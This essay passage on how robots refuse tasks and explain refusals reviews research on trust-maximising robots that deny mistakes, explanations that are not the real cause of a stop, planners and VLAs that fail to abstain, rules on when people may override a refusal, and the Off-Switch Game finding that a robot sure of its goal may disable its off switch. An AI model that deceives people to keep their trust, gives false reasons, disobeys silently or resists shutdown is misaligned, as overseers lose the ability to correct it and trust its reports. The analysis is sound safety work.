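The simulated robot gets the explanation bonus when it chooses to refuse with an explanation, but it doesn't produce any words, so there is no explanation that could be true or false. Risk is also the only kind of problem it has to explain. It can learn when to explain a refusal, but not whether to mention its motors, its rated load, the supervisor's authority or a more urgent job.

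The trust formula doesn't check whether the refusal was warranted either. With the numbers from the crate example, the simulated supervisor's trust would rise from 0.60 to its maximum of 1 after 14 explained refusals in a row, even if every crate was light enough to lift. The robot would lose reward for leaving the work undone, but this wouldn't lower the supervisor's trust. A real supervisor would suspect a fault and call a technician well before the fourteenth refusal.

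If a designer added sentences to the benchmark and rewarded the robot according to how much people trusted it afterwards, the robot might learn to give whichever reason people like best. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of what it might learn. In the paper's online experiment, people could send simulated robots to deliver medicine in a hospital or steer the robots themselves. The robots failed a quarter of the deliveries they made alone, then gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial such as "I didn't make a mistake."

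From the choices of 16 participants, the researchers estimated how likely trust was to stay high or recover after each message.

| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

A robot that used these estimates to maximise trust would deny its mistakes to people who trusted it and give long explanations to people who didn't. It would choose its message to suit the listener, regardless of what had gone wrong. The sample was small and the differences may not hold up, but any estimates not tied to the facts would create the same incentive. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that is at fault.

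An empathic manner could cause a similar problem even if the robot says nothing false. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students take turns with a robot dog to search for cubes that helped them decipher a code. Some dogs found useful cubes and others made frequent errors. Some also followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube and lowered their heads when the student didn't. Students trusted an attentive dog that searched badly about as much as a competent one. If the dog searched badly and ignored them, they trusted it much less.

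This trust was supposed to be in the dog's ability to do the task, which the dancing didn't improve. A warehouse robot rewarded for gaining trust could likewise learn that sounding worried about the crate works as well as estimating its weight correctly. Empathic refusals can still be useful, since a supervisor who hears "I'm worried this could fall on someone" at least learns what the danger is. But the robot should get credit for identifying the danger, and sounding worried shouldn't make up for a bad estimate.

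Designers could reduce these risks by blocking any reason that the robot's own records contradict, as masked PPO blocks dangerous commands, instead of making truth a term in the reward. A large enough gain in trust could outweigh such a term. With false reasons blocked, a robot that has measured 62 kilograms against a limit of 50 could say that the crate is over its limit, that it might drop the crate, or that it can bring a dolly. It could not blame a broken motor when its records show that the motor works, but it could learn from people's reactions which of the permitted statements to say first.

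Such a filter would depend on accurate records. If the scale in the robot's arm is faulty, the robot will unknowingly give a false reason, and the supervisor will need a number to catch the error. If the robot says "That's 12 kilos over my limit," she can compare its figure with the label on the crate.

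## Robots run by large AI models: what they refuse and what reasons they give

The Nao on the desk takes its reasons from written rules, so a designer can read the rules and list every reason it could give. Many newer robots are controlled by a large AI model trained on huge amounts of text, images or recorded robot motion, and nobody has written down when they will decline or what reasons they could give.

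Developers use these models in two main ways. A *planner*, a language model that often also accepts images, turns an instruction and a camera picture into a list of steps for other software to carry out. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, turns images and words into motor commands with no written plan in between.

A planner produces text, so it can produce a refusal with a reason as easily as a plan. Its tendency to refuse comes from the examples and ratings its developers trained it on, and from any standing instructions the robot's maker adds to each request. A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces only movements, so it can't decline a task unless someone trains it to hold still or adds a part that can speak or stop the arm.

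### GPT-4 and the monitor

Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024) ran an early test of a language model's reasons for rejecting commands in *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*. They gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, eight short scenes in which somebody asks a robot to do something improper. In one, a colleague wants a robot supervisor to tell its subordinate to knock over a monitor. In another, a pharmacist asks a robot to dispense medicine that it has already dispensed.

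GPT-4 ranked five replies it was given for the robot: agreeing, refusing without a reason, refusing because of the situation, refusing because of the robot's role, and refusing because of both. It ranked agreeing last in seven scenes and fourth in the pharmacy scene. Its first choice in the pharmacy was the reply that the medication "is already dispensed", which is also what the pharmacist most needs to know.

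The researchers then showed one scene each to 100 people and asked whether the role, the situation or both equally mattered most in explaining the refusal. Sixty-four people chose differently from GPT-4. With three options, picking at random would match people's choices about a third of the time, so GPT-4's 36 matches are roughly what chance would produce. (Each scene had only 12 or 13 participants, which makes the comparison for any single scene very rough.)

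Wen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 tends to include everything, while people somewhat prefer only the key information. Their figures only partly support this preference, since 44 of the 100 participants said both kinds of information mattered equally. The preference is clearer in the replies people wrote themselves. Of the 57 replies that gave an explanation, 32 mentioned the situation and 12 mentioned the role.

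Some of these replies would also be more useful to a colleague than any of the prepared replies GPT-4 had to choose from. Seven were about authority, such as "Only Mark's manager or someone higher up may make that request." Five offered an alternative, such as helping a student understand an exam question instead of giving the answer. The prepared refusals all began "No, I cannot do it", and none mentioned that the monitor might break.

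Eighty people rated GPT-4's top choice of reply as appropriate or highly appropriate. Their ratings depended strongly on whether they agreed that the robot should refuse. There was moderate evidence that the ratings did not depend on whether people would have chosen the same reason. If so, people who agree with a refusal may accept a poor reason for it. Wen and colleagues recommend using such models as a first check for improper commands, but not relying on them to work out why a command is improper.

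### Noticing that an instruction makes no sense

Some tasks, such as knocking over a monitor, are possible but wrong. A robot also has to notice when a task is impossible or an instruction is based on a false assumption, and current planners are surprisingly bad at this.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on 6,069 instructions, each paired with one of 1,250 images from robotics datasets. The instructions were harmless, but the planner was supposed to withhold a plan for each one. Some named an object missing from the image ("Give me the rubber duck"), and others could have meant any of several objects. The set also included impossible requests, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, and questions that needed a sense of smell. A planner passed if it acknowledged the problem or asked about it.

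The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0 per cent of the instructions. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, which Google makes specifically for robots, abstained on 16.5 per cent. Across the six models in the main comparison, the average abstention rate was 41.3 per cent when the object was missing but only 2.6 per cent when several objects fitted the description. GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings, perhaps because it found more ways to work around the problem.

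When GPT-5.4 should have abstained, its most common mistake was to pick one of several plausible targets without asking (964 cases). If there are two drums and a worker says "Bring me the drum," the robot may therefore bring the wrong one without indicating that the request was ambiguous. In another 430 cases, the model invented a target. Some of the other mistakes are more forgivable. In 287 cases, the model planned to search for an object that wasn't in view and then carry on, which is often what a warehouse robot should do.

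On a sample of 1,000 tasks, Gemini Robotics-ER abstained 18.2 per cent of the time with its usual prompt and 90.8 per cent when the prompt included a policy on abstaining. Adding an example of each kind of problem raised this to 93.6 per cent. The model may already have been able to spot most of the problems but produced plans because the usual prompt seemed to call for them, or it may have become more likely to decline any task, whether or not the task had a problem.

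The test can't distinguish these explanations because it contained no feasible instructions, so a planner that declined everything would have scored 100 per cent. The scoring also recorded only whether the planner acted or abstained. A planner that declined to put the keyboard in the cup, saying the cup was full of coffee, would pass even if the cup was empty.

Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, paid more attention to what the robot says. They trained IVA, a VLA that can also produce text, on pairs of valid and false instructions for nine simulated tasks. Some false instructions were plausible, such as opening "the middle block" in a scene with drawers, and some were absurd, such as "open the top elephant". The model either acts on the instruction or explains the problem and suggests something it can do. The published paper reports that IVA improved detection of false premises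 by 58.89 per cent over earlier methods, and successful responses to them by 27.89 per cent.

According to the project page for *IVA*, the model detected all of the plausible false instructions and 97.78 per cent of the absurd ones, but completed only 42.67 per cent of the valid tasks, slightly more than the model it was compared with. A worker would therefore get a good explanation when the robot refused an absurd request, such as opening an elephant, but would see it fail at more than half of the valid ones. The tests used the same nine tasks as the training, so they don't show how well IVA would notice a false premise in an unfamiliar job.

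### Models that always start moving

Most VLAs have had no such training. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the recorded demonstrations these models learn from. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The training data therefore contain no examples in which the robot should do nothing, so the model produces a movement for every input.

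Jang and colleagues tested six models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. When the instruction was blank, all six started moving in every one of 200 trials. Five of them completed an unrequested task in 30.5 to 94.0 per cent of trials.

Two versions of GR00T, a robot model from Nvidia, also received impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither ever held still, and they completed some other task in 61 and 73 per cent of trials. When the researchers asked for a different feasible task in the same scene, the two models did it in 92 and 96 per cent of trials. The instructions therefore determined which task the robot did, but not whether it did one. A person who asks such a robot for the impossible may see it complete a different task, such as placing a wine bottle on the rack, instead of refusing or obviously failing.

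In some tests, instructions barely affect a model's success rate. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials on 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for one trained with them. The scenes were so similar to those in training that the image was usually enough to identify the task.

This makes it hard to make a VLA careful by instructing it. Jang and colleagues put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before each instruction. It stopped none of the six models from acting without a task, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before. A planner can treat such a sentence as a policy, but these VLAs processed it as more text that affected the choice of task.

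A robot that fails at an impossible task may look as if it refused. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) checked for this by altering valid simulated tasks so that the instructions contradicted themselves, named missing objects, or were otherwise impossible to follow. They ran eight vision-language-action models (VLAs) on both versions. With the altered instructions, six of the eight still completed the original task more than half the time, for example by using a familiar object in place of the missing one.

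Hou and colleagues looked at cases where a model could do the original task but didn't complete it after the change. On average, the robot's gripper still made 59 to 74 per cent of its usual approach towards the object. It had started the job and gone wrong later, a pattern the researchers call Failed Persistence. Results varied a lot around these averages, and not every failure fits the pattern. But it would be wrong to count all of the failures as refusals, because the robot often hadn't decided to refuse.

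Telling the models to check the instruction first didn't reliably help. For one of them, π0-FAST, the completion rate fell by 20.8 percentage points on the altered tasks, but also by 38.8 points on the valid ones.

### Judging that a task would do harm

A robot needs to know about the scene and its own body to notice that a task is impossible. A harmful task is harder to recognise in one respect, because nothing physically prevents the robot from doing it. The two abilities need separate scores, since a robot that correctly reports a missing cup may still pour water over a laptop when told to.

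*SafeAgentBench* (2024) tested nine planning systems on hazardous tasks. The most cautious rejected 10 per cent of them, and five systems rejected none. *SafeMind* (2025) later ran the same benchmark with a different OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and got higher rejection rates. One system, LLM-Planner, rejected 37.0 per cent of the hazardous tasks described in detail and 13.3 per cent of those described abstractly. Rejection rates evidently depend a good deal on the set-up, so a buyer shouldn't expect either paper's figures to hold for a different robot.

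LLM-Planner also completed 32.3 per cent of the detailed hazardous tasks, leaving about 31 per cent that it neither rejected nor completed. Someone who counted only accidents would call those cases safe, although the system presumably tried the tasks and failed.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to distinguish robots that avoid a hazard through good judgement from those that merely lack the skill to complete the task. It pairs each dangerous scene with a harmless one that needs the same movements. In one pair, the robot has to put a power bank on either a tray or a cooktop. If it puts the power bank on the tray but not on the cooktop, lack of skill can't explain the difference. The benchmark also records whether the robot approaches the object, whether it reaches a point where the harm is nearly irreversible, and whether it finishes the task. A robot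 that drops the power bank just above the cooktop is still counted as committing to the hazard.

The researchers trained four vision-language-action models (VLAs) only on harmless tasks. As the models improved at these, they also carried out more of the dangerous tasks. For example, the success rate of one model, π0, rose from zero to 24 per cent on a harmless pouring task and from zero to 18 per cent on the dangerous version, pouring onto electronics. Chen and colleagues report the same pattern on a real robot arm.

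A new robot may seem cautious because it isn't very capable, and become more dangerous as its maker improves it. A company that tests what its robots refuse should repeat the tests after each update, even if the update was only meant to make them better at their jobs.

### Stopping halfway

A robot may also have to abandon a task it has already begun. For example, a worker might notice that the destination bay is next to the battery chargers only after the robot has lifted a drum of solvent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, found that models that decline a task at the start can behave quite differently once a task is under way.

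Researchers modified a vision-language-action model (VLA) in several ways to stop it from doing a prohibited task, such as turning on a stove. They then let the original model begin the task and switched control to a modified one. Some modified models never turned on the stove when they controlled the robot from the beginning, but they turned it on in nearly every trial when they took over early in the task, and in every trial when they took over midway. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding, which would count as a successful refusal in a test that recorded only whether the robot finished.

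Liu and colleagues propose training the model on what to do instead. They take demonstrations of the prohibited task and replace the movement at every moment with an instruction to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. The model learns from these and from ordinary demonstrations of permitted tasks at the same time, by reducing

total error = error in holding still + error in doing permitted tasks

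Without the first part, the model carried on with the prohibited task almost every time, and without the second, it could no longer do any of the permitted tasks. With both, the model completed 1.3 per cent of prohibited tasks after taking over, compared with 99.7 per cent for the original, and caused no recorded drops or falls. A rival method, which taught the robot to return its arm to a resting position, let it complete 11.6 per cent of prohibited tasks and caused accidents in 4.1 per cent of trials.

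The researchers used only tasks in which holding still was safe, and checked this beforehand. Holding still would be the wrong response for a robot halfway through pouring a solvent. It also gives people no information, which can make them lose confidence in the robot, as happened with the arm that froze in Violette and colleagues' experiment. A robot that stops with a drum in the air should say that it has stopped on purpose and whether it is safe to approach.

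### What stopped the robot, and what it says stopped it

VLAs rarely stop by themselves, so developers add something to stop them. Chen and colleagues tried a separate vision-language model that checks the instruction and the camera image at the start and about every 20 steps after that. It either allows the VLA's movement or makes the robot hold still. How reliably the robot stops then depends on that model, which misses some kinds of problems.

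Jang and colleagues tried a simpler gate, which calculates the robot's first movements twice, once with the real instruction and once with a blank one. If the results are nearly the same, the instruction has had little effect, so the robot holds still. With five of the six models, the gate kept the robot still in at least 96 per cent of trials with no real task and wrongly stopped at most 5 per cent of valid tasks. With the sixth model, π0.5, it wrongly stopped 22 per cent of valid tasks.

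They also trained GR00T to hold still when the instruction was blank or meaningless. The trained models never completed a task in those cases, though their arms often drifted. But when an instruction named an object that wasn't there, the models completed some other task in 66 to 70 per cent of trials, about as often as without the training. They had learned to recognise meaningless instructions but not to tell whether a task was possible. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained with examples of refusals, which relied on superficial patterns when dangerous and harmless scenes looked or sounded alike.

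With these methods, the reason a robot gives for stopping may not be the actual one. Suppose a warehouse robot has a VLA to move its arm, a gate like the one above, and a language model to speak. A worker tells it to take a drum of solvent to the bay beside the chargers, but a passing forklift drowns out most of the sentence. The garbled words barely change the planned movement, so the gate stops the arm. The language model receives a camera image and a signal that the arm has stopped, and it produces the explanation, "I won't put solvent there, because it's next to the battery chargers."

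This is a good reason, but it isn't why the robot stopped. The worker chooses another bay without harm that day, but he now believes the robot checks for chargers. The next week, he gives a similar order in a quiet aisle without looking at the bay first, and the robot carries the drum straight to it. Nobody designed the robot to deceive him, but its explanation misled him much as a false excuse about a broken gripper would have.

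A planner that decides and explains in the same reply may still give a reason that didn't cause its decision. A language model produces its reply a piece at a time, so if it begins with "No" and then gives a reason, that written reason can't have caused the "No". A reason that comes first can influence the decision, but doesn't have to. Training might instead have made the model decline almost anything that mentions solvent, wherever the drum was going. In the rule-based Nao, by contrast, the sentence about safety comes from the same rule that blocked the order.

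The twin scenes in *HazardArena* suggest a way to test a robot's stated reason by changing only what the robot cites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot refuses to take the solvent to the bay in 19 out of 20 trials and always gives the chargers as its reason. A tester moves the chargers to another building and updates the robot's map. If the robot still refuses 18 times out of 20, the chargers made hardly any difference. The tester then puts them back and says "the blue drum" instead of "the solvent". If refusals fall to three, the robot was mostly responding to a word. If the chargers were the real reason, refusals should fall in the first test and stay high in the second, as long as the robot can tell what is in the drum.

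This test takes many trials and shows only what usually matters. To identify what decided a particular refusal, the robot needs a record of which part stopped it. A designer could then let the language model phrase the reason but not choose it. In the forklift case, the robot would say, "I didn't get a clear instruction," and the worker would repeat the order. If the part that stopped the arm left no reason, the robot should say, "I've stopped, and I don't know why." That answer is unsatisfying, but it will send the worker to a technician instead of giving him a false idea of what the robot checks.

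### Developers' rules on declining openly

Some AI developers publish rules for how their models should refuse. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, a model may decline as a conscientious objector but should be open about declining. It shouldn't deliberately do a worse job while pretending to do its best. It doesn't always have to give its reasons, but it should tell people what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not mislead people by saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

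Under either set of rules, a robot that could carry the drum shouldn't claim that its gripper is too weak.

Permission to withhold the reason for a refusal suits a chat program better than a warehouse robot. A chat user who gets an unexplained refusal can usually look elsewhere without endangering anyone else, but a worker whose robot refuses to put solvent beside the chargers may use a hand truck to put it there himself. In a shared workspace, the robot should therefore explain its refusal unless it has a specific reason not to, such as somebody's privacy or a suspected theft. Even then, unless it is speaking to a suspected thief, it can say what kind of refusal it is and who can find out more: "I'm able to open this door, but I won't. Ask the shift supervisor."

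Rules about honesty also apply most directly to models that produce words. A planner might follow them and announce, "I won't turn on the stove," while a separate vision-language-action (VLA) model that has already started the task turns it on anyway. The announcement can be true only if the planner is able to stop the arm.

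## Who may overrule a robot's refusal

A robot can refuse for a true reason, explain it clearly, and still be wrong about what should happen. Slavkovik and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to build robots that never let people make the final decision. In their position paper, they propose which refusals a user may override and what the user has to do first.

### Four checks and a table

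Under the proposal, a robot checks, in a fixed order, whether a commanded task is feasible, whether it is safe, whether it complies with legal, ethical and social norms, and whether it is an efficient use of the robot's time. If the task fails a check, the robot refuses and gives its reason.

Checking every command in full would slow the work down, so designers have to choose when the robot runs a full check. They could list types of command that the robot always refuses, or set triggers for a full check, such as a low battery or an order that interrupts another task. The robot could also check a random selection of commands at first and learn which kinds tend to fail. But if one worker handles most of the dangerous goods, the robot might learn to question his commands rather than commands involving those goods.

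Whether the user may override a refusal depends on the reason for it:

| Reason for refusing | May the user override it? |
|---|---|
| Not feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient (the robot has more important work, or the task is another agent's job) | In an emergency |

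The first row covers inability reasons, the last covers priority reasons, and the rest cover permissibility reasons. Authority reasons have no row of their own.

Under the rules in the table, the reason a robot gives for refusing can determine whether a worker may override the refusal. The warehouse robot that wouldn't block the emergency exit said that doing so would violate safety regulations. That is a legal objection, so the worker could override it. If the robot had said that people might be trapped in a fire, the objection would have been about the safety of others, and the worker could not have overridden it. The worker also could not have overridden the refusal if the robot had falsely said, "I can't reach that spot."

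Checking safety before norms helps here, because a robot that reports the first failed check would call the blocked exit a danger to others. But this works only if its software recognises the danger the regulation is meant to prevent. A robot that only has "keep exits clear" on a list of rules would offer the worker an override.

### What each side has to provide

Slavkovik and colleagues want two channels of communication, one for the robot's justification and one for the user's reply.

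A robot that refuses a task because it is infeasible only needs to describe what it tried, but one that refuses for safety reasons needs to provide a safety analysis. If the robot cites a norm, it also has to explain why the norm exists. For the pallet, the robot would mention both the regulation and the people who might need the door.

A user can override a refusal based on safety or efficiency by proving that they have the authority to do so and accepting liability for the result. To override a refusal based on a norm, the user also has to argue the point in a structured dialogue. Designers still have to work out when such a dialogue should end. Without a rule for ending it, a user could win through persistence alone, or the robot could prolong the argument until it is too late to do the task.

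After an override, the robot also runs the command through its checks again. This matters when a command has several faults, because a worker who accepts a risk to himself hasn't yet heard that the command is also illegal.

"In an emergency" is harder to apply, since somebody has to declare the emergency and the person with authority may be elsewhere. A robot that requires a supervisor's badge could delay help for a casualty, while one that accepts anybody's word has the same weakness as the Nao that accepted "I will catch you". One answer is to set the standard of proof by how much harm a false claim could do. If the only risk is a scratched robot, it can accept the worker's word at once and the claim can be checked later.

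Even then, someone other than the worker may have to pay for the scratch. In one of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, a passenger tells a robot taxi to leave the road, which is safe for her but will damage the car. They ask whose car it is to damage, and a taxi rarely belongs to its passenger.

### Whose risk is it?

The paper contradicts itself about whether users may overrule a refusal meant to protect them. Its discussion of examples puts the robot guide dog among the cases where obeying would lead to direct, serious harm, and says the human should have no choice. Later it argues that people should be able to challenge a refusal that protects them from themselves, and in the table they can override it.

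What the user knows seems to explain the difference better than the degree of harm does. Harm might explain it, since being hit by a car is much worse than a sore back, but the table has no column for severity. The blind owner gave the order without knowing that a driver was about to run the red light, so she hasn't accepted that risk. There is also no time to explain it to her, and waiting delays her by a few seconds. A worker who still wants the robot to hand him a bag after hearing that it is heavy for one person is making an informed choice about his own back.

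The paper's other example doesn't fit its own table. To show that protecting users can go too far, Slavkovik and colleagues describe a medical robot that refuses a risky procedure a surgeon considers necessary. The patient bears the risk of the surgeon's order. If the patient counts as part of the surroundings, the surgeon may not override the robot at all, even if the patient has agreed to the operation.

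A better test would be whether the people at risk know about the danger and have agreed to it. The surgeon could then proceed with the patient's consent, and the guide dog could keep its owner on the pavement. A warehouse worker still couldn't order a robot to carry a load over his colleagues' heads, because he can't consent for them.

The table's row on efficiency also looks too strict, because under it a person could override the robot's refusal only in an emergency. Slavkovik and colleagues arrange six of their examples roughly by how acceptable it would be for a person to disagree with the robot. The most acceptable case is disagreeing with a cleaning robot that leaves a spill to another robot. Supervisors change the order of work all day, and one who wants the spill cleaned now shouldn't need an emergency to override the refusal.

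### When "I can't" is a mistake

Under the rules in the table, users can't override a robot that refuses a task as infeasible. No order can recharge a battery, but the robot acts on its own estimate of what is feasible, which may be wrong. Suppose a robot says that it can't reach bay 6 because the door is shut, but a worker can see that the door is open and that the sensor on its frame is hanging by a wire. The rules give the worker no way to insist that the robot go.

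Part of the trouble is that the original table's column heading, "refutable", blurs the difference between correcting the robot and overriding it. If a robot refuses a task because it registers a door as shut, anyone standing beside the door may be able to correct it by showing that the door is open, but nobody can override the refusal if the door really is shut.

When a robot refuses a task because it thinks the task is impossible, the worker should be able to tell it to check again or to try. Trying is harmless if the robot only has to drive up to a door and stop, but more dangerous if it has to handle a drum of solvent with a gripper it thinks is jammed. The robot checks feasibility first, so it won't yet have considered safety when the worker tells it to try. It should do so before it moves.

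The robot's account of what it observed is especially useful here. If the robot says "The door sensor reads shut," the worker knows which part to look at instead of going to look for another bay, as he would if it said "Bay 6 is unavailable."

### Can a user take on the liability?

Two of the examples involve a robot taxi and an illegal U-turn. In one, the passenger needs to get to a hospital, and in the other, she is in a hurry and points out that there are no cameras or police. Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, so they think a person should be able to make one break a norm, provided the person understands this and accepts liability.

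An agreement with a taxi can't transfer every kind of liability. The passenger can promise to pay the fine, but she generally can't make herself the only person the law may punish, because criminal responsibility depends on what people did and what the law says about them. Her promise also doesn't bind a cyclist hit by the car, who never agreed to it and may still claim against the taxi company or the manufacturer. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

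In a workplace, the promise to accept liability may also be unfair. A loader whose supervisor is shouting at him to get the lorry out will press "I accept liability" without thinking. If something goes wrong, the company then has a record it can use to blame its lowest-paid employee, although in many legal systems it would still be liable for what he did at work.

The table's "yes" to overriding refusals based on norms is too broad. An office assistant robot refuses to send phishing emails to a mailing list because doing so would be wrong. Under the table, its user could prove his authority, argue his case, accept liability and have the emails sent. Slavkovik and colleagues forbid overrides that physically endanger bystanders because bystanders can't consent to the risk, and the people on the mailing list haven't consented to being defrauded either.

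The rule works better for norms that mainly protect the user. In another example, a robot won't bring a homeowner a beer because he is an alcoholic. The robot may be right to object, but he should probably have the final say about what he drinks in his own house.

It is still worth recording that someone accepted responsibility, because the record shows that a person with authority knew about the problem and chose to go ahead. But accepting responsibility can't make an illegal act legal. The passenger on her way to hospital may well have a legal excuse, but it would come from the emergency rather than the agreement.

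### The case for letting people decide

Formal models of obedience offer a more general argument for overrides. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action and whose goal is to do what is best for a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the game as beginning with chance setting the action's value. The person knows this value, but the robot has only a belief about it.

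If the person always decides correctly, the robot's gain from leaving the decision to her is

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the action's value to the person, switching off has a value of 0, and E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. The first term is the value of letting her decide, since she allows the action only when it is good. The second is the value of the best choice the robot can make by itself. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

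Suppose a supervisor has told a robot to put a pallet in front of what looks like an emergency exit. The robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that builders have bricked up the door, in which case putting the pallet there scores 10 points. Otherwise the exit is in use, and blocking it scores minus 30. These numbers are invented.

| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Puts the pallet there without asking | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 |
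| Refuses outright | 0 |
| Points out the door and lets the supervisor decide | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

Supervisors make mistakes. If the supervisor chooses wrongly with probability e, whatever the state of the door, letting her decide is worth 7 − 16e. That is 3.8 when e is 20 per cent, and letting her decide remains better than refusing until she is wrong about 44 per cent of the time.

The result changes if the robot is certain that the exit is in use. Letting her decide is then worth −30e, so if there is any chance that she will make a mistake, refusing outright looks better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general: a robot that is sure what the person wants has reason to defer only if the person never makes a mistake. If the robot is sure but wrong, it will refuse a harmless task however often she explains that the door is gone. Too much doubt is also a problem, because a robot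 that can't tell good actions from bad ones isn't much use.

Some people should not be able to overrule a robot's refusal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The guide dog's owner can usually judge for herself, but when the dog refuses a command, she lacks the one fact she needs to decide.

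The argument also assumes that the person deciding weighs all the harm, which may not be true in a shared workspace. The supervisor gains the 10 points, while other people would suffer from a blocked exit. If she considers only her own convenience, she will say yes whether or not the door is in use, so letting her decide is worth −2, the same as not asking. The model therefore supports letting people overrule a robot about their own interests, but it gives much weaker support to overrides that put colleagues at risk, which the table marks "no".

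### When the robot misunderstands what people want

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, make a case for disobedience. In their model, a person gives a series of orders and sometimes chooses badly. The robot uses the orders to estimate what she cares about, then does whatever scores best on that estimate, even if she ordered something else. They measure what this achieves as

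autonomy advantage = average value of the robot's choices − average value of the orders

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and that it obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

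The proof assumes that the robot knows what kinds of things the person giving the order might care about. Suppose a worker tells a robot to put a crate in the far bay. The robot considers only distance and congestion, so it scores the far bay at −6 and the near bay at −2, concludes that the worker made a mistake, and uses the near bay. But the crate holds vaccines, and only the far bay is cold. This adds 20 points to the far bay's score, bringing it to 14, so the robot's choice is 16 points worse than following the order.

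Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that the person might care about. Robots whose models lacked some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose models also included irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have but still did better than the obedient robot, so it is safer for a robot to consider too many features than too few.

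They also suggest a way for a robot to notice that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its own estimate, after a single order, would have led it to do the same. With their method of estimation, a robot with a good model should nearly always agree. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. This improved results for robots with missing features. In a warehouse, the trial period would suit questions such as which bay to use, but it would be a bad idea if one of the ten orders were to block an exit.

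Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. That seems right when the robot disagrees about what the person wants. It is less convincing when the robot has detected somebody behind the pallets, because the person giving the order may not know anyone is there.

The model's robot also disobeys silently. A robot that asked, "The near bay is closer. Shall I use that?" would learn about the vaccines from the reply and lose almost nothing. The model can't measure the value of giving a reason because its robots never give one.

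### Refusing a task and resisting a stop

"The Off-Switch Game" models a person's decision to stop a robot as possibly mistaken. In that model, a robot that is sure of its goal but doubts the person's judgment has a reason to disable its off switch. Workplaces should not allow robots to disable their switches, even if they allow them to refuse tasks.

It makes sense to let almost anyone stop a robot while restricting who can override its refusals. A visitor who isn't allowed to order the robot to carry a box should still be able to stop it from running over a foot. When a robot refuses to move a box, the box stays where it is. But a robot that resists a stop keeps moving, and the person who ordered the stop may have seen a hand in the mechanism. Obeying a mistaken stop usually causes only a delay.

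Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if a robot drops a drum it is lifting, or a car halts in the fast lane because a toddler inside pressed a button. These cases are reasons to design a safe way of stopping, such as holding the load still or pulling over, but they don't show that the robot should judge whether the person had a good enough reason to stop it.

The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model learns about the person's wishes only from whether she presses the switch. They note that if it could learn in other ways, it might do best to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. That is a good reason to put the stop in a separate safety system, where the robot's reasoning about its task can't affect it.

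### Stops under the 2025 robot standard

The main international standard for factory robots, ISO 10218-1, already separates stops from decisions about tasks. Its 2025 edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers three kinds of stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, while the safety system triggers a protective stop. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, explains that the third kind, the normal stop, should halt the robot safely, for example without dropping its load. It is partly meant to keep people from using the emergency stop for everyday pauses.

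The standard also covers restarting. If a protective stop halts the robot because somebody has walked into its path, a worker may have to reset it once the area is clear. This isn't an override, because the robot hasn't refused anything. Taping over the sensor to keep the robot going is much worse than an override, because it removes any check on who is in the way.

The standard's contents include clauses on status indicators and warning devices, but none on refusing a task or explaining a refusal. Its scope is also too narrow to cover all the cases in Slavkovik and colleagues' paper. It is written for workplaces closed to the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult. ISO excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so the nurse robot, the guide dog and the sandwich-making robot need other rules.

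### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for new machines, including many robots. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, it starts to apply on 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive.

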